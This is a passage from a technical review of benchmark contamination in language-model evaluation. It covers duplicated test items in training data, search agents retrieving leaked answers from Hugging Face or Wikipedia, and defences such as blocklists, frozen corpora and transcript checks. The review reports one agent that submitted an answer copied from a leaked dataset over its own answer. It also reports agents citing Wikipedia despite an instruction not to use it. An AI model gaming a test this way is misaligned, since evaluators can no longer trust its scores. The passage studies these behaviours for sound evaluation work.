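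The experiment still used a large share of duplicates. The 4 in 10,000 figure comes from MBPP, whose tasks are standard beginner's exercises, while the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Because they duplicated all the seen items at once, one training example in twenty was a MuSR mystery. The models were also trained on each example ten times. After five passes, Olmo 3 showed no gain on unseen items, and part of its later lead arose because the clean model got worse.

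Both experiments are also limited because the researchers trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and could inspect the training data of only one model family. Larger commercial training sets may well contain more semantic duplicates, since many developers now generate rewordings on purpose, but nobody outside the companies can check.

### Why removing the matches often changes so little

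Several developers report that contamination barely affected their results. *IronLLM* (2026), on small language models for robots and other devices, describes using both n-grams and embeddings to search for test items. The developers scored their models on the full benchmarks and again without the matching items. The two scores differed by less than 2.5 points on most benchmarks, and on several the score rose slightly after the matching items were removed. In the *SRPO* check, dropping the three flagged problems moved the MATH-500 score from 81.2 to 81.0.

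These reports and the soft contamination study do not contradict each other, because dropping items from a test measures something narrower than contamination. Suppose a share c of the items matches the training data, and the model scores a on those and b on the rest. The full score is ca + (1 − c)b and the cleaned score is b, so the difference is

c(a − b)

Removing matching items from a benchmark changes the score little if few items match, whatever happened in training. Three problems out of 500 cannot move a score by more than 0.6 points. The change is also small if training on the duplicates helped with all items equally. In the MuSR experiment, a model trained on one set of semantic duplicates scored 87.5% on the seen half and 87.9% on the unseen half. Removing the seen half would raise the score by 0.2 points, and a developer would conclude that contamination had no effect, although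 the model had gained more than 20 points from it. By contrast, with exact copies of MBPP items, the model scored 63.0% on the seen half and 48.8% on the unseen half, so removing the seen half would lower the score by about 7 points.

A small difference therefore rules out widespread memorisation of the items the search found, but not a gain spread across the whole benchmark or the effect of duplicates the search missed. The flagged items may also be harder or easier than the rest, which could explain why some scores rose after cleaning.

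Training two models is a better test. For *MultiSynt/MT*, the researchers trained two models with 0.6 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one with the matching documents and one without, and tested both on five benchmarks. They present the results as confirmation that the removal had no measurable effect. The comparison would reveal a gain across a whole benchmark, but only from documents that n-grams can find, because both training sets kept any paraphrases. Models that small probably also memorise less than large ones.

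The amount of exposure also differs. The K2 team found matches in less than 0.03% of the documents in every dataset, while the MuSR mixture contained 5% duplicates and the models were trained on it ten times. Contamination may have little effect when it makes up a tiny share of a large training run, but a large effect when it is concentrated in the last stages.

Few developers can afford to train a large model twice, so Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second benchmark instead. It should test the same skill in a different form, and the model should score well above chance on it. New questions in the old format would expose memorised answers, but new MuSR mysteries would probably have shown the same inflated score, because scores rose as much on unseen items as on seen ones.

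## Blocking copies when a model searches the web

Many current benchmarks let the model search the live web during the test. A typical agent sends a query to a search engine, reads a list of addresses with short excerpts, opens some of the pages, and repeats this until it can answer. Filtering a stored crawl doesn't affect this search, because the agent never uses the crawl. The search may return the reference article, its mirrors, or a page listing the test's answers. Researchers call this *search-time contamination*, and it can affect a model even if its training data contained no test items.

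### Answers on Hugging Face

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named the problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They ran three of Perplexity's search agents on GPQA, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, 2,500 expert-written questions). They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a page whose address contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name. Hugging Face is a platform where researchers share models and datasets. The rates were about 3.4% for HLE, 1% for SimpleQA, and 2% to 4% for GPQA. In one log, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in a copy of the dataset, and submitted the copied one.

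HLE and GPQA restrict access to their official datasets and include a *canary string*, a marker that helps developers find the test and exclude it from training data. Neither measure stopped the leaks, because other users had uploaded unrestricted copies, some with the marker removed.

To test whether the copies mattered, Han and colleagues reran the contaminated questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Those questions made up only about 3% of the test, so the overall score would fall by half a point at most. The contamination rate also depends on the search tool, as agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

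Other sites may also have leaked answers. When the researchers limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, so later pages had helped. But some of those pages may have contained useful new information rather than leaked answers, and the date filter relied on incomplete records.

### Three levels of leakage

An address can show that an agent came across a page about the benchmark, but not that it saw the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore distinguish three levels:

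- *Benchmark metadata*: the search results include an address that names the benchmark or belongs to a site that often hosts test questions. The agent has not yet opened the page.
- *Question context*: a page that the agent opens contains the question's wording, or the passage behind it, but not the answer.
- *Explicit answer*: the page contains both the question and the correct answer.

The researchers matched web addresses against a list of patterns to detect the first level. These include benchmark names, sites such as GitHub and the flashcard service Quizlet, and general words such as "quiz" and "test". The general words can also match ordinary medical pages, such as one about a blood test.

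For the second level, they found the longest common substring, which is the longest unbroken run of characters that occurs in both the question and the page:

overlap = length of the longest common substring / length of the question

The overlap is 1 if the page contains the whole question, but changing one word in the middle cuts it to about half. The method section does not give the overlap above which a page counts as a copy.

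A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judged whether a page contained an explicit answer. Its instructions required the page to reproduce long stretches of the question verbatim, alongside the correct answer. A version of the question that gave the patient a different age did not count. This strictness limits false alarms but also misses reworded copies.

The researchers compared only this judge with human labels. On the MedQA benchmark, its precision was 94.9% (37 of the 39 cases it flagged were correct). On part of the Medbullets benchmark, its precision was 100% and its recall was 83.3%. That recall is based on at most 12 real cases, because the judge flagged only ten in all of Medbullets. The address patterns and the overlap measure have no published precision or recall.

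The main experiment used Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose logs record every search and every page it opened. It answered 6,803 questions from six medical benchmarks. Most come from licensing and entrance exams or practice material for them, and HLE-149 has 149 checked biology and chemistry questions from HLE. The table gives percentages, some calculated from the published counts.

| Benchmark | Questions with an address match | Questions with an explicit answer | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, no address match | Accuracy, explicit answer found |
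|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 31.5 | 2.7 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 97.1 |
| MMLU (medical) | 29.8 | 7.7 | 94.9 | 94.2 | 97.6 |
| MedMCQA | 74.5 | 24.3 | 87.3 | 90.2 | 94.9 |
| MedXpertQA | 40.6 | 0.9 | 40.6 | 37.6 | 73.9 |
| HLE-149 | 48.3 | 2.0 | 24.8 | 20.8 | 100 |
| Medbullets | 31.9 | 3.0 | 76.2 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

Across the six benchmarks, the agent correctly answered 94% of the questions for which it had found an explicit answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues say this accuracy is above 95% however hard the task, but on MedXpertQA it was 74%. Websites sometimes list the answer options in a different order, which can mislead an agent that copies the answer's letter.

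The researchers also tested three commercial agents on the first 100 MedQA questions. Gemini Deep Research visited a page with both the question and the answer for 60 of them, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the copies probably added little. Step Deep Research found such pages for nine questions. Valyu, which seems to search a curated set of sources, found none. It found them much more often on PubMedQA, whose questions come from abstracts in PubMed, a medical database that Valyu can search. The paper's appendix reports leaks for 65 of 100 PubMedQA questions, although its main text gives a rate of 78%.

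### Were the leaked questions equally hard?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that leaks raised scores by up to 4% on HLE-149. They give no formula for a corrected score, but the figure matches the difference between the agent's accuracy on all questions (24.83%) and its accuracy on those without an address match (20.78%). They therefore seem to have corrected the score by dropping every question with a match.

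Explicit answers cannot account for the whole difference, because the agent found them for only three of the 149 questions, which added at most 2.0 points. Chance could explain the rest. Accuracy was 29.2% with an address match and 20.8% without, a gap of only about 1.2 standard errors with so few questions.

The number of points that leaks add to a score is

c(a − a₀)

where c is the share of questions with a leak, a is the accuracy on those questions, and a₀ is what the accuracy on the same questions would have been without it. Dropping the leaked questions replaces a₀ with the accuracy on the other questions. That works only if both groups are equally hard, which the researchers say they assume.

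Their results make this doubtful. On MedMCQA, accuracy was 62% for questions where the agent found the question's text without the answer, compared with 90% where it had no address match. Seeing the question again is unlikely to lower accuracy that much, so these questions were probably harder. Hard questions lead to longer searches, which give the agent more chances to find a copy. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes a way to train open language models, shows a close link between search length and difficulty on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. Accuracy was 88% for searches that ended within 25 steps and below 30% for those that took more than 50.

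Dropping all the matched questions would raise the MedMCQA score from 87.3% to 90.2%, which would imply that leaks had lowered it. The formula gives a more plausible result when applied to explicit answers only. Leaks added 2.5 points if a₀ is 84.7%, the accuracy on all questions without an explicit answer, or 5.4 points if a₀ is 72.5%, the agent's score with search turned off. The largest inflation may therefore have been on MedMCQA rather than HLE-149.

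Han and colleagues ran the same questions with and without the leak blocked, which avoids assuming that contaminated and clean questions are equally difficult. On GPQA, accuracy was no higher on the contaminated questions than on the rest, but blocking Hugging Face still lowered one agent's accuracy on them, an effect that comparing the two groups had missed.

In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of comparison for five open agents on BrowseComp. They flagged a question if the agent's searches or page requests matched a list of patterns and a language model confirmed that the retrieved content closely matched the question. The table shows the results in percent, with the accuracy on other questions calculated from their figures.

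| Agent | Questions leaked | Accuracy on these, unblocked | Accuracy on these, blocked | Accuracy on other questions, blocked | Overall drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2 | 91.6 | 46.5 | 60 | 5.1 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3 | 89.1 | 62.2 | 66 | 2.7 |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8 | 86.9 | 75.4 | 69 | 0.6 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3 | 81.0 | 76.2 | 64 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1 | 77.8 | 51.9 | 71 | 0.5 |

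With the leaks blocked, the leaked questions were harder than the others for three agents and easier for two, so no standard adjustment would correct for assuming equal difficulty. For Agents-A1, that assumption would give an inflation of 3.6 points instead of the measured 5.1. However, some of the groups of leaked questions are small, and 2.1% of BrowseComp is only 27 questions. The drops in score also include any harm from blocking legitimate pages.

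Leaks of this size can change a ranking. Agents-A1's score fell from 63.4% to 58.3% after blocking, which put it below Pang and colleagues' own 9-billion-parameter model, at 61.6%.

### A Wikipedia article as the live reference

*Wiki Live Challenge*, by a different group of Wang and colleagues, shows the problem in a benchmark that uses 100 Wikipedia articles as references. Editors created the articles between 1 March and 1 December 2025, and all of them passed Wikipedia's "Good Articles" quality review. The researchers chose recent articles so that they would be newer than the models' training data. But the agents wrote their versions between 15 and 19 December, when the newest article had been online for two weeks and the oldest possibly for more than nine months. A model could also know about a new article's subject from many earlier sources, as with parasitic ants, the subject of one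 of the 100.

The only barrier Wang and colleagues describe was an instruction not to use Wikipedia, which did not mention mirrors. Several agents cited the original article anyway. Perplexity Deep Research cited it for 33.8% of its statements, Gemini-3-pro Deep Research for 23.4%, and Gemini-2.5-pro Deep Research for 14.7%. The other six agents with usable citations were below 5%, and two of them were at zero. These rates count only citations, so an agent that read the article but never cited it would have a rate of zero.

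Even after the researchers dropped the statements that cited the article, the three agents with the highest leakage rates scored highest for covering its facts, at 28.8% to 30.8%. The next best agent scored 25.1%. The top three may have searched more thoroughly, or some facts from the article may have remained under other citations. Two open agents rarely produced usable citations, so the filter could hardly have worked on them.

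The researchers describe this filter only for the coverage score. In a separate test of writing quality, a language model used 39 criteria to compare each agent's article with the Wikipedia article. An agent that had read the Wikipedia article could have borrowed its structure and choice of topics.

### Blocking addresses

Blocking pages in the search software is more reliable than telling the model to avoid them, as long as the block covers every way of reaching a page. *Iris* (2026), a report on search agents, describes software that removes Hugging Face's dataset and app pages from search results, blocks attempts to open them, and checks requests again in case the model supplies an address from memory. Pang and colleagues also filter the agent's search queries for benchmark names and restrict its access to local files, which might contain the answers.

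A blocklist of web addresses covers only the places that someone has already found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 prints the company's blocklist for HLE. Besides Hugging Face and homework sites such as Course Hero, it contains individual pages, including a post on X, a Hacker News discussion and a few blog articles. These pages were presumably added because they discussed the exam, and the next such post will get through until someone adds it.

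The gap is wider for a Wikipedia reference because copies are spread thinly over thousands of websites. The software should at least block the article itself, its versions in other languages and the Grokipedia article with the same name.

Broad patterns also remove legitimate evidence. Anthropic's list blocks all of Hugging Face, including documentation for many AI models, and all of Qiita, a Japanese site where programmers publish technical articles. Blocking GitHub would be worse for questions about software. In a benchmark like *Wiki Live Challenge*, blocking all of Wikipedia would remove background articles on related subjects, though the benchmark's builder may want that if the task is to write from original sources.

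### Scoring each page as it arrives

The search software could compare every page with the reference text before the agent sees it, and withhold any page above a similarity ceiling. This would catch a mirror at an unknown address. For a test made of questions, the software would compare the page with the question instead, since a one-word answer appears on many unrelated pages. The excerpts in search results need the same check because they may contain the answer.

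Ceilings based on shared wording also miss paraphrases and translations during live search, and they block pages that quote the article or that Wikipedia copied. These mistakes are harder to correct in live search because nobody can read the borderline pages beforehand, so the software should record what it withheld. It should also track how much of the reference text the agent has seen in total, because several partial copies could together supply the whole article.

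*Agent2World* (2025) describes a check that pools pages in this way, but only after the test. In this system, agents write code that simulates an environment, and one of them can search the web. For each task, the researchers joined all the text that this agent had retrieved and looked for any run of ten tokens that also occurred in the reference solution. They found none in the 32 tasks of one benchmark or the 18 of another, though a copy with renamed variables could have passed. For encyclopedia text, a rule based on a single ten-word match would flag too many pages that aren't copies.

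A builder could apply a similar check to *Wiki Live Challenge* by downloading every page that an agent cited and measuring how much of the Wikipedia article each page contains. This would catch mirrors that the agent cited, but not those it read without citing.

### Searching a frozen collection

If every agent searches the same stored pages, the builder can again remove clones before the test, and others can repeat the test later under the same conditions. CMASS and BrowseComp-Plus both take this approach. BrowseComp-Plus is a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document library, and Anthropic has reported results on it. If a task does not need the web, the builder can cut the connection. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) cut off web access so that agents working on databases could not download the correct labels from Hugging Face.

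A frozen collection still contains any copies its filter missed. Valyu's results on PubMedQA show that even a curated set of sources leaks answers if the test's author wrote the questions from the same documents. Freezing also doesn't stop a model from answering from memory. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp questions without searching.

The collection may also lack pages that a legitimate search would have found on the live web. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested the effect of such gaps by removing every document that supported an answer from the BrowseComp-Plus library, leaving only irrelevant or misleading ones. A question counted as solved if at least one of a model's four attempts was correct. Six models solved an average of 26.1% of the questions without search, but only 6.2% when they searched the depleted library. One of them, MiniMax M2.5, fell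 from 44.5% to 8.0%. The agents abandoned correct answers from memory when they could not confirm them. The same could happen if a blocklist or a similarity ceiling removed the only pages that supported an answer.

### New and private questions

*LiveBrowseComp* also introduces a benchmark of 335 questions, each depending on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before its construction. Every model tested scored below 2% without search. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about as much effort on both.

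Using new questions doesn't require hiding any evidence from the agent, but it restricts the benchmark to recent events, and their protection soon weakens. The *LiveBrowseComp* questions are now on Hugging Face, where the earlier leaks occurred, and future models may learn the facts in training. New questions also work better for benchmarks that ask for short answers than for those that ask for encyclopedia articles. When the reference text is a Wikipedia article, the answer is online as soon as the article is published, even if its subject is recent.

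Keeping the questions private prevents an agent from looking them up, but outsiders then cannot check them for errors. The questions may not stay private, because the agent sends parts of them to a search service and, as Han and colleagues warn, published logs can leak them. A builder who wants a private reference text has to commission one and so gives up the main advantage of Wikipedia.

### Checking the logs afterwards

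The last defence is to read what the agent retrieved and correct its score. Anthropic did this for HLE in addition to blocking web addresses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed every transcript and flagged those in which the tested model might have found an answer on a page about the exam. People then checked the flagged cases, and Anthropic counted the confirmed ones as wrong.

Anthropic improved this first check in February 2026, found three cases that the original had missed, and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's HLE score from 53.1% to 53.0%. In March it found three more missed cases on BrowseComp and lowered that score from 83.97% to 83.73%. These small corrections don't show how many cases the earlier checks had caught.

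Log checks require detailed logs, but many commercial agents provide only a summary and a list of the pages they visited. A reviewer searching for pages that discuss the benchmark may also overlook a mirror of a Wikipedia article, because it looks like an ordinary source.

Counting every flagged answer as wrong can be too harsh, because the agent might have succeeded without the leak. The improved check flagged 11 BrowseComp questions for a multi-agent version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran these questions, and eight answers were still correct. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, whereas marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9%.
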